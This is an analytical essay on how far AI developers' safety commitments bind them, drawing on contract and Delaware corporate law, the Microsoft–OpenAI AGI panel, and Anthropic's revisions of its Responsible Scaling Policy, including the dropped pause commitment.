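- The change did not interfere with vested benefits, meaning rights that employees had already earned, such as pensions.

Pacific Bell kept the policy for about six years and gave more than five months' notice before ending it. In Chin's view, the policy was not illusory, because the company had to follow it until it ended.

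The managers' best argument was that the words "so long as" fixed the policy's duration. Chin replied that a future event fixes a contract's duration only if people can tell whether it has happened, and he thought a material change to a business plan was too vague for that. Chief Justice George, dissenting, pointed out that Pacific Bell had called the condition "a specific economic standard" and said it was not claiming to have met it. George's argument is stronger, because a company can hardly concede that it has missed a standard nobody can measure. He also warned that under the majority's rule, an employer's promise would be "only as good as the employer's desire to keep the promise". The majority's answer bound the federal court that had asked the question, and that court then ruled for Pacific Bell in a decision reprinted in Hall Approved's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*.

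Under *Asmus*, the wording of a promise's end point matters for an AI developer in California. If a company promised its staff to hold back dangerous models until the risks were "sufficiently minimized", a court might find that condition as vague as Pacific Bell's and let the company drop the promise on reasonable notice. The promise in draft (c) ends when V issues a dated certificate, which is much easier to ascertain.

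Illinois judges took a stricter view of a similar promise. In 1971, Holy Cross Hospital in Chicago issued a handbook saying it would choose whom to lay off by criteria that included length of service, and would put laid-off employees on a priority list for rehiring. In 1983 it added a disclaimer that its policies were subject to change and were not a contract. It dismissed four long-serving nurses in 1991, and they sued under the 1971 terms. The hospital argued that they had accepted the disclaimer by continuing to work after 1983.

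In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Doyle v. Holy Cross Hospital* (1999), Justice Miller applied the ordinary rule that a change to a contract needs consideration, meaning something given in return. The hospital wanted to reduce its nurses' rights but had given them nothing in exchange. Their continued work did not count as consideration, because a nurse could then have kept her promised job security only by resigning. The hospital objected that it might have to apply different terms to employees depending on when they had joined. Miller acknowledged the inconvenience but saw no reason to release the hospital from obligations it had chosen to take on. The decision allowed the nurses' lawsuit to proceed. An Illinois appeal court later reached the same result for another employee because he too had received nothing in return for his employer's new disclaimers (opinion on Case.law).

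Miller limited his ruling to employers that had not reserved a right to make changes, and developers usually do reserve one in their safety frameworks. The Arizona Supreme Court went further in a 1999 decision that Chin rejects. It held that an employer needed its employees' agreement to change a layoff rule that had become part of their contracts, even though it had reserved the right to amend its handbook and the employees had signed an acknowledgement. The judges worried that an employer could otherwise alter the terms and fire someone on the same day. California, by contrast, treats the offer of continued work as enough in exchange for worse terms.

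### What the courts looked for

The outcomes depended on how much notice the company gave, whether the change applied only to the future, whether it spared claims that had already accrued, what the other side received in return, and whose consent it required. A claim accrues once the events that give someone a right to sue have happened.

A change can apply only to the future and still harm someone who already has a claim. Suppose a developer breaks draft (c) on Monday by launching without a certificate. On Tuesday it deletes the clause that lets the hospital group collect a penalty. Even if the deletion applies only from Tuesday onward, the group loses its practical means of acting on Monday's breach. Halliburton's terms avoided this by tying the protection to the date of the dispute, so the old rules still governed disputes that arose before a change.

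Protecting accrued claims does not help the hospital group if the developer changes the clause before launching a model above level X. This limit matters more for safety than it did for employment. Until the launch there is no breach, so the group has no accrued claim, even if the model is ready to launch. Pacific Bell's managers were in a similar position in 1991. They valued their job security but, according to the court, had no vested right to it.

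Requiring fresh consideration or consent gives the other side a chance to refuse an amendment. But consent can be a weak protection if it is too easy to give. Pacific Bell's managers consented by continuing to work, and a developer could write that a customer accepts any new terms by logging in after receiving them. The hospital group would be less likely to consent by accident if amendments required written consent from a named officer of the group.

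### Four amendment clauses for draft (c)

If the contract with the hospital group contains no amendment power, the developer normally cannot change draft (c) alone. Even Chin confined his rule to contracts in which only one side makes a promise, and the hospital group has promised to pay for a subscription. To change the draft alone, the developer needs the group to agree to an amendment power, and the group can bargain over the conditions for using that power. Adding conditions that make a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision is called entrenchment.

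Suppose the group first accepts an unrestricted power to amend: "The developer may amend this clause at any time." In June, with safeguards S still three months away, the developer can delete draft (c) at 9 a.m. and launch at 10. A Texas court might well call the clause illusory from the start. A California court could find that the clause bound the developer until 9, so that launching at 8 would have been a breach. It might also imply a duty to give reasonable notice, though the words "at any time" would make that duty harder to imply, and adding "without notice" would make it harder still. At worst, the group has a right to be told before the launch that the pledge is gone, which at least lets it look for another supplier.

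If the contract requires 90 days' written notice, the developer would gain almost nothing by giving notice of an amendment in June, because the notice period would end in September, when the safeguards should be ready anyway. If it launched in July, the group could sue under the old wording. But if its researchers predict in February that the next model will pass level X, the developer can give notice then and be free by the time it wants to launch. It could also send a notice every quarter, so that a notice period has always recently ended. The contract could prevent this by making a notice lapse unless it names the model concerned and the developer uses it within, say, 30 days of its taking effect. The group would also need a clause like Halliburton's, or the developer could launch in July and give notice that it will amend the promise in October, with the change applying from 1 June.

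The parties could close the gap before the launch by adding that no amendment applies to a model that has already crossed level X, and that any notice still running when the model crosses it lapses. The developer then couldn't drop the pledge for a dangerous model it had already built, which is when the pressure to do so is strongest. It might still avoid the clause by postponing the test that places a model above the level, choosing an easier test, or stopping training just below level X until its notice has run out. The trigger could instead be the amount of computing power used in training, which is easier to verify from records but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The clause would also stop the developer from replacing safeguards S with a better protection for that model, so someone else would need the power to approve the substitute.

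Under a fourth version, the developer may amend draft (c) only with Verifier V's written consent. V could approve a better safeguard within days and refuse a change prompted only by a rival's launch. This deals with new knowledge better than a fixed notice period, because V can look at the developer's reasons. But V's consent offers little protection if the developer can replace V, or if V depends on the developer for most of its income. The consent requirement must also cover changes to itself. Otherwise the developer could first delete the words "with V's written consent" and then amend the pledge without V.

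Under all four versions, if the developer can cancel the whole contract on a month's notice, it can escape the pledge by dropping the customer. Halliburton's programme had separate conditions for amending it and for ending it, and the hospital group would need the same. One solution is a term that keeps draft (c) in force for a year after cancellation, for any model that existed when the contract ended. If the developer cancelled, it would then lose the group's fees and still be bound by the promise for that year.

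### Changes that both parties want

These conditions restrict what the developer can do alone. If the hospital group agrees, they can normally change any part of the contract, including a clause that forbids changes. Like the third party in Schelling's bet, the group might sell the developer a release, or it might give up draft (c) because its doctors want the new model as soon as possible. A clause requiring V's consent would not necessarily stop them either, because they can agree to remove it if V is not a party to the contract and has no rights under it.

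American contract law allows some outsiders to prevent this. Under section 302 of the Restatement, the parties to a contract can give a right to an intended beneficiary, a person outside the contract whom they mean to be able to claim its performance. Someone who merely happens to benefit has no such right. Section 311 then sets out when the parties lose the power to change what they gave. They keep it by default, unless the promise itself rules out changes. They lose it if the beneficiary, before hearing of the change, does one of the following:

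- It materially changes its position in justified reliance on the promise.
- It sues to enforce the promise.
- It agrees to the promise at the request of one of the parties.

When one of these things happens, lawyers commonly say that the beneficiary's right has vested.

Suppose the contract names a patients' association as entitled to enforce draft (c), and the developer asks the association to countersign. Once it signs, the developer and the hospital group can no longer agree between themselves to withdraw the promise. But the association needs to read the whole contract before signing, because a beneficiary's right is generally subject to the contract's other terms. If those terms let the developer amend the contract freely, the developer can still delete the promise.

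Section 311 gives the public at large much less protection. A court could easily find that a city's residents benefit from draft (c) only incidentally, since the parties were arranging a software subscription. Even if the contract named "all members of the public" as beneficiaries, most of them would never hear of it, so they would not rely on it, sue or assent to it before the parties changed it. A representative body can do these things on their behalf. It might still sell its consent to a change, but it has less reason to do so than a customer who would get a discount. A company's charter or the terms of a trust can also require outside consent, and different rules govern their amendment.

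### The expert panel in the Microsoft and OpenAI agreement

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest commercial partner, shows how quickly two parties can undo an arrangement that gives outsiders a role. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and some of its rights would end when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Until October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and therefore when those rights would end.

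The definition of AGI had changed before. Simon Willison, a software developer who has traced the clause's history on his blog, quotes a report that linked AGI to profits. Under documents OpenAI had given investors, the relevant figure was the total profit of about $100 billion to which certain investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. A profit figure is easier to verify than a claim about intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence.

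On 28 October 2025 the companies announced new terms. Both said that once OpenAI declared AGI, "that declaration will now be verified by an independent expert panel" (Microsoft, 2025). TechRepublic reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* that Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030. Microsoft also kept the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's programming interface through its Azure cloud service until AGI.

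The panel had much the same role as V in draft (c), because OpenAI could no longer trigger the consequences of AGI just by announcing it. But OpenAI still controlled the first step. If it built AGI and didn't declare it, the clause as announced gave the panel nothing to verify. That was adequate for the clause's purpose, which was to protect Microsoft from a premature declaration. A clause meant to warn the public would have needed to let the panel start an inquiry itself.

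On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they amended the agreement again. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reported that OpenAI could now offer all its services through any cloud provider, so Microsoft had agreed to give up an exclusive right that was meant to last until AGI. The same day, Willison described the AGI clause as deceased, just under six months after the expert panel was added to it.

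This does not appear to be a breach. The panel protected Microsoft, which was entitled to trade that protection for other terms. Regulators and members of the public who had hoped for an independent finding on AGI had no contract with either company, and the published terms gave them no right to the panel's verdict.

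## Safety policies that developers have rewritten

A developer can usually change its published safety framework with only the approval of its own managers or board, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI each needed the other's agreement to drop their expert panel. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023 and had amended it eight times by July 2026. The company logs its changes, so its record shows how a developer amends its commitments when nobody outside can block it.

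### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more dangerous. The 2023 version contained a promise much like the sample pledge, though it covered training as well as deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reprints the central sentence, in which Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their ASL.

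Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The trust could object to a change but not veto it. The procedure has barely changed since. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice.

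The changelog in the same document gives this history:

| Version | Removed or loosened | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Several fixed testing rules; an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards when models could act autonomously | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below | A further threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; a review of all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards |
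| 2.2 (May 2025) | Protection against sophisticated insiders at ASL-3 | None |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The pause commitment | Risk Reports, a safety roadmap, some external review |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | None of substance | A clearer research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | None | Power for the trust to request external review and approve the reviewers |
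| 3.3 (May 2026) | None stated | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Access to fully unredacted Risk Reports for all regular-clearance staff (now at least 200 employees) | A duty to disclose that a redaction exists |

Before replacing the first version of its policy, Anthropic reviewed how well it had complied. On the web page where it tracks the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the safety margin the policy specified. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded partly by lengthening the testing interval from three months to six and replacing the fixed margin with a more general requirement. The new rules may have been better, but a developer that had made the same commitments to a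 counterparty would have had to ask the counterparty to agree to the changes.

The spring 2025 changes caused more suspicion because of their timing. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it built an ASL-3 model, so that it would not reach one level of danger before defining the next. It withdrew that promise on 31 March and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

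Critics objected that Anthropic had launched an ASL-3 model without the promised definition of ASL-4. The company explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. It had removed the promise seven weeks before the launch, so the launch broke no promise about ASL-4 under the policy then in force. A developer that raised a threshold the day before a launch would have the same defence. Anthropic's tracking page describes version 2.1 as a set of minor updates and mentions the new commitment to review thresholds, but it omits the dropped commitment to define ASL-4, so readers have to find the withdrawal in the changelog.

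The May amendment narrowed the range of insiders that Anthropic's security had to stop from stealing a model. Version 2.1 had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, whereas version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft. The argument seems reasonable, but Anthropic made it eight days before releasing a model under the standard, and outsiders could not tell whether its engineers had learned something about the threat or had found the old requirement too hard to meet.

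### Version 3.0 drops the pause

Anthropic kept the core of its original promise until 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company removed that language on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem, in which each party's restraint achieves little unless the others join in. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections regardless of what others do. The policy moved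 security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model into the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its public models and some internal ones and explains whether the company thinks their benefits justify their risks. It also has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for its safety work. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals but that they are "not hard commitments". An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The July 2026 text defines such a model as one that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because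 of automated research. Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies, but in April the trust gained the power to demand a review, which makes the requirement less dependent on the company's decision.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describe the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It did give up a promise about future models, where a commitment would have mattered most.

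### Other companies' room for manoeuvre

Anthropic's retreat was unusually visible, but other developers had also reserved the freedom to change their policies. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they explained the changes publicly. This condition does not limit what a company may change.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders would learn from the acknowledgement that OpenAI had used the clause, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the other conditions had been met. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety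 Framework of February 2025 is looser. The company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations in the field adopt similar ones, and the framework sets no test for when enough of them have done so.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise, even when the wording stays the same. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed a set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company on what it had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on the security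 of model weights.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had done what an indicator required. The company may have guarded its weights well but not said how, since describing its defences can help a thief. A company can also earn points by publishing a procedure that its staff ignore. Nor do the scores show whether signing made a difference, as a company might have taken the same precautions anyway. They do show that most signatories had not given the public enough information to check their promises.

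### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's policy allowed revision, and Holden Karnofsky relied on this in defending the change. He led the work on version 3.0 and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He had wanted the policies to push companies into working harder on safeguards, to test rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He had never counted on a voluntary pause, and METR's original outline suggested that companies include a clause releasing them from their commitments in case less careful rivals rushed ahead. In his view, the first policy should not have sounded so much like a unilateral promise.

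The critics who replied to Karnofsky had expected Anthropic to use its power to revise the policy to adjust safeguards as it learned more, not to delete the rule requiring a pause if safeguards were missing. Some said that people had made career decisions relying on that rule. Karnofsky answered that a new kind of risk management was always likely to change fundamentally. He guessed that these claims of reliance were partly true, but had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

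Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of Anthropic, as saying that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy "binds them to a mast". In a written exchange, a member of the public complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the person of not having read the policy. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger maintained that he had been describing where the lines were and had not claimed that they would never move.

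Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded more. He thought version 3.0 was an improvement, but wrote that the original text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the new policy reflects. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

No court would find a breach of contract, because Anthropic had no counterparty and its board used the procedure that the policy provided. But the critics have the better case that Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the word. Even under contract law, a promise means what a listener may reasonably understand it to mean, and listeners had heard Anthropic's staff use the policy to answer the same doubt that later proved justified.

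The old text supports them too, because it already said what Anthropic would do about reckless rivals. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor whose scaling was likely to bring imminent global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. A reader could fairly infer that Anthropic would not relax its policy for competitive reasons unless these terms were met. In February 2026 it did so by amendment, without claiming that the conditions for the exception had been met.

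Williams and Freund argue that the exit clause had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, and they had already thought an actual pause unlikely, so the policy change worried them less than it worried others. But they agree that Anthropic had failed to correct a widespread impression that the pause was binding.

Karnofsky also objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked. He had begun pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. Internal resistance like this probably prevents a hasty amendment in the week of a launch, but its strength depends on how many people inside the company object. Nobody outside the company could block the change, and the next amendment might have taken only a week if the doubters inside had left or changed their minds.

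The two sides were closer on what Anthropic should have done than the dispute suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz preferred that Anthropic back out openly in February rather than quietly just before a dangerous launch. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but reached a similar view after comparing three options: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise and using the exit clause, or dropping the promise and explaining why. They preferred the last, partly because using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

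That comparison assumes the promise was a bad one to keep. Karnofsky tries to support this assumption with a general case against rigid commitments. He argues that early rules are often wrong, that rigid rules distort safety work, and that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer.

### The case against rigid commitments

Anthropic's record strongly suggests that early rules are often wrong. The company specified a numerical margin between its current models and the next threshold, then found that the science of testing could not support one. It redefined its threshold for automated AI research in version 3.0, clarified it in April 2026 and revised it again in July, saying that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Karnofsky adds that Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of biological and chemical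 misuse was low. Nine months later, despite a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so testing had not established a clear line between safe and dangerous models.

These errors are a good reason to let someone correct the rules, but they don't show who that should be. A verifier with the right to approve better safeguards could have replaced the numerical margin as easily as Anthropic's board did. Vaguer rules are also not necessarily safer. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes from press coverage, warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

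Karnofsky bases his claim that rigid rules distort safety work on his time at Anthropic. Many people there understood the old policy to require protection against theft by states once models reached the next level of capability. The leadership thought models might well reach that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore had an incentive to conclude that a model was below the threshold, and a reason not to plan for a standard they could not meet.

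The same account gives the best evidence for strict rules. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would have been less resistant to jailbreaks without the policy or something very like it. Making them resistant needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the ASL-3 standard gave them a common obligation. He concludes that targets work well when they are ambitious but achievable. That is sensible advice about how demanding a target should be, but it doesn't settle whether the target should be binding. Another way to counter the incentive to understate a model's abilities is to let someone other than the developer decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

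His replacement for strict rules has had some success. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals, launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also describes a harder goal, to build an internal system by January 2027 that could match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks. The programme pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reported success in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. A company can therefore do valuable work towards goals that do not bind it. But Anthropic chose these goals partly because it expected to meet them, and it judged the results itself. The results provide little evidence of what it would do if a safety goal conflicted with a launch.

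The argument that a lone pause may not reduce risk is the strongest of the three. In Gan's model of three competing labs, restraint by one lab achieves much less than the same restraint by all. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but say it should lead Anthropic to press harder for regulation than it had.

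The argument supports a commitment to pause unless rivals are pressing ahead without safeguards. It does not show that the developer should be free to drop that commitment for any reason. A model with fixed rules of competition also leaves out the influence a pause might have on rivals or governments. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

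In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the delay proactive and denied that a particular safety or security risk had prompted it. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that its shares jumped on the news.

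The episode weakens the idea that competition makes it impossible for one developer to hold back alone, and one day's share price suggests that investors do not always punish such restraint. Whether the pause reduced the overall risk depends on what rivals did with the six weeks, which was unknown when Amodei wrote. The pause is also a poor test of commitment, because Anthropic had no obligation to anyone to make it. The company was free to extend it in January, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported it might, or to cut it short. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. He responded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. Amodei himself thinks voluntary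 commitments are insufficient and wants legally enforceable standards.

### A costly way out

Economists have had a version of this argument about governments. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that a policymaker who decides afresh each time can do worse than one bound by a rule. The usual case for discretion is that such a policymaker can always do what a good rule would have required, and can do better when circumstances change. But people act on their expectations of a policy before the policymaker makes the final choice, as the homeowners who build on a flood plain do, and the policymaker cannot undo what they did.

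People acted on Anthropic's policy in the same way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the company and its staff had used it to recruit people worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment but doubted that it had made regulation weaker. To the extent that Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, amending the policy in 2026 could not undo the choices people had already made because of it. Karnofsky judges a revision by whether the change is good on its merits, but this leaves out the harm done when recruits, rivals and regulators learn to discount the next promise.

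Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone could see any departure from them, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested a two-year delay before new rules took effect, which would be far too long for a safety framework. Anthropic abandoned several of its 2023 testing rules after thirteen months because they did not work, and following them for another two years would not have made anyone safer.

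Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) offers a compromise between binding a government and leaving it free to respond to crises. In her model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but it can still overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times, overruling isn't worth the penalty, so the banker's stricter policy holds. When a severe shock hits, overruling would be worth it, and the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The best penalty is large enough to restrain the government in ordinary times but small enough to let it respond to a crisis.

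Under the sample pledge, the price would be a fee for launching without safeguards S. Suppose such a launch is worth $300 million to the developer if it comes two weeks ahead of a rival, and $2 billion if it comes immediately in an emergency, perhaps a wave of cyberattacks that the new model could help hospitals repel. The developer would launch in both cases if there were no fee, and in neither if the fee were $5 billion. A $500 million fee would deter it from launching just to beat the rival but still let it launch in the emergency.

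These numbers make the fee work as intended, but a real developer's might not. If beating the rival were worth $2 billion, the developer would pay the fee for a purely commercial reason. If engineers found a safeguard better than S but delaying the switch cost the company only $100 million, the developer would not pay, and the public would have to wait for the better protection. A fee tests how much the developer wants to get out of the commitment, which is a poor guide to whether it should. An outside verifier could check the developer's reason, and the fee could then be lower if the verifier accepts it.

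To use its second exit clause, Anthropic would have had to admit publicly that its own systems were part of a serious risk and spend money lobbying for regulation. Karnofsky considered waiting until Anthropic needed that clause and did not think waiting would obviously have been a mistake, but on balance he preferred to rewrite the policy. The board could choose the rewrite because it required no such admission or spending. A burdensome exit can restrain a developer only if amending the promise is at least as burdensome as using the exit.

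## How far a company can tie its future directors

A developer can make a safety promise harder to change by writing it into the company's governing rules. Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's operating company, are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law largely determines how hard those rules are to change and who can challenge directors who ignore them.

### Five places to put a promise

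| Where the promise is | Who can change it | Vote normally needed | Who can sue if the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management policy | Executives | None | Usually nobody |
| Board resolution | The board | A majority of directors at a meeting | Stockholders, if a director or officer breached a duty |
| Bylaw | Stockholders, and usually the board too | A majority of the shares at a meeting, or of the board | Stockholders |
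| Certificate of incorporation | The board and stockholders together | A board resolution, then a majority of the voting shares | Stockholders |
| Rights held by a separate trust or foundation | Whoever its documents and the company's charter name | Often the holder's consent | The holder |

If executives adopt the sample pledge as a policy, they can also withdraw it. If the board adopts it by resolution, the executives must follow it, but the directors can repeal it at their next meeting. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is roughly as binding as a board resolution, because the board approves its amendments. A stockholder who sued over a breach would usually have to do so on the company's behalf, after showing that the directors could not judge the matter impartially, and any damages would go to the company.

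Bylaws are standing rules for running a company. Most charters let the board amend them without a stockholder vote, so moving the pledge into a bylaw may add little. Stockholders can adopt bylaws too, but in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008) the Delaware Supreme Court held that a bylaw should set the procedure for directors' decisions and not dictate the decisions themselves. A bylaw could probably require the board to read verifier V's report before voting on a launch, but one that banned the launch until V approved would be open to challenge.

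The certificate of incorporation, or charter, is the company's founding document. Directors who changed their minds about a pledge in the charter could remove it only if holders of most of the voting shares agreed. Willison (2026) found from Delaware records that Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit.

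A separate trust or foundation can withhold consent even when the directors and most stockholders agree. How well it works as a check depends on who chooses its members and who can change its terms.

### Why directors must keep their own judgment

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts a company's business under the direction of its board, except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Stockholders elect directors to use their own judgment, so courts are suspicious when directors promise not to use it or when one board tries to restrict the next.

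In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), Quickturn was fighting a hostile bidder that planned to replace its board. The company had a "poison pill", a device that makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board withdraws it. The directors added a rule that a newly elected board could not withdraw the pill for six months if doing so would help such a bidder. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the rule because it deprived the new directors of power over a matter of fundamental importance, and a limit of that kind had to be in the company's charter.

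In *Omnicare v. NCS* (2003), the board of NCS, a struggling pharmacy company, had promised to put a merger to a stockholder vote even if it stopped recommending the deal, and two stockholders with most of the votes had agreed to vote for it. A rival then offered more than twice as much. The Delaware Supreme Court voted three to two not to enforce the arrangement because the board had not kept a "fiduciary out", a clause letting directors withdraw when their duties to stockholders require it. The dissenters replied that NCS might have had no deal at all without offering the buyer certainty, which illustrates Schelling's point that giving up options can be valuable.

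A fiduciary out would badly weaken the sample pledge, because the developer could launch whenever its directors concluded that their duties required it. A rival's announcement in June might be reason enough. But *Omnicare* concerned the sale of a company, and boards routinely sign other contracts that have no such clause and bind their successors for years. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reprints a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, "regardless of actual usage". Directors elected in 2030 will inherit those deals as they would a lease or a loan, even if they regret them. They can still decide how to run the business, including whether to break a contract and pay damages.

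Draft (c), in which the developer promises the hospital group to wait for V's certificate, looks like a contract of this kind. The group pays for a service, and the developer accepts a limit on its conduct in return. Section 141(a) is more likely to invalidate a contract that is mainly about who runs the company.

### Giving someone a veto

When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed a contract with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his approval for most major decisions. He also held 96.8 per cent of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). A pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023.

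Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, held in February 2024 that the approval rights were void under section 141(a). Vice Chancellor Laster distinguished commercial contracts from internal governance arrangements. A lender may insist on approving large asset sales to protect its loan, but Moelis's rights supported no comparable exchange. The company could have put the rights in its charter but used a private agreement instead.

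Many companies had similar agreements with founders and investors, and Delaware's legislature responded within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company contract with current or prospective stockholders to restrict its actions or to require someone's consent before it acts. The board decides the minimum the company must receive in return. A contract term is unenforceable if it would be unlawful in the charter, and directors still owe their usual duties when they sign or perform the contract.

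On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling because the fund had sued too late. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that delay can defeat a challenge to a voidable act, meaning one that a court may set aside, but not a challenge to a void act. The court found that the rights were at most voidable, because the company could lawfully have achieved the same result through its charter, and that the fund had missed the equivalent of a three-year deadline. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the rights were valid. It remains uncertain whether a board can give this kind of veto to someone who owns no stock.

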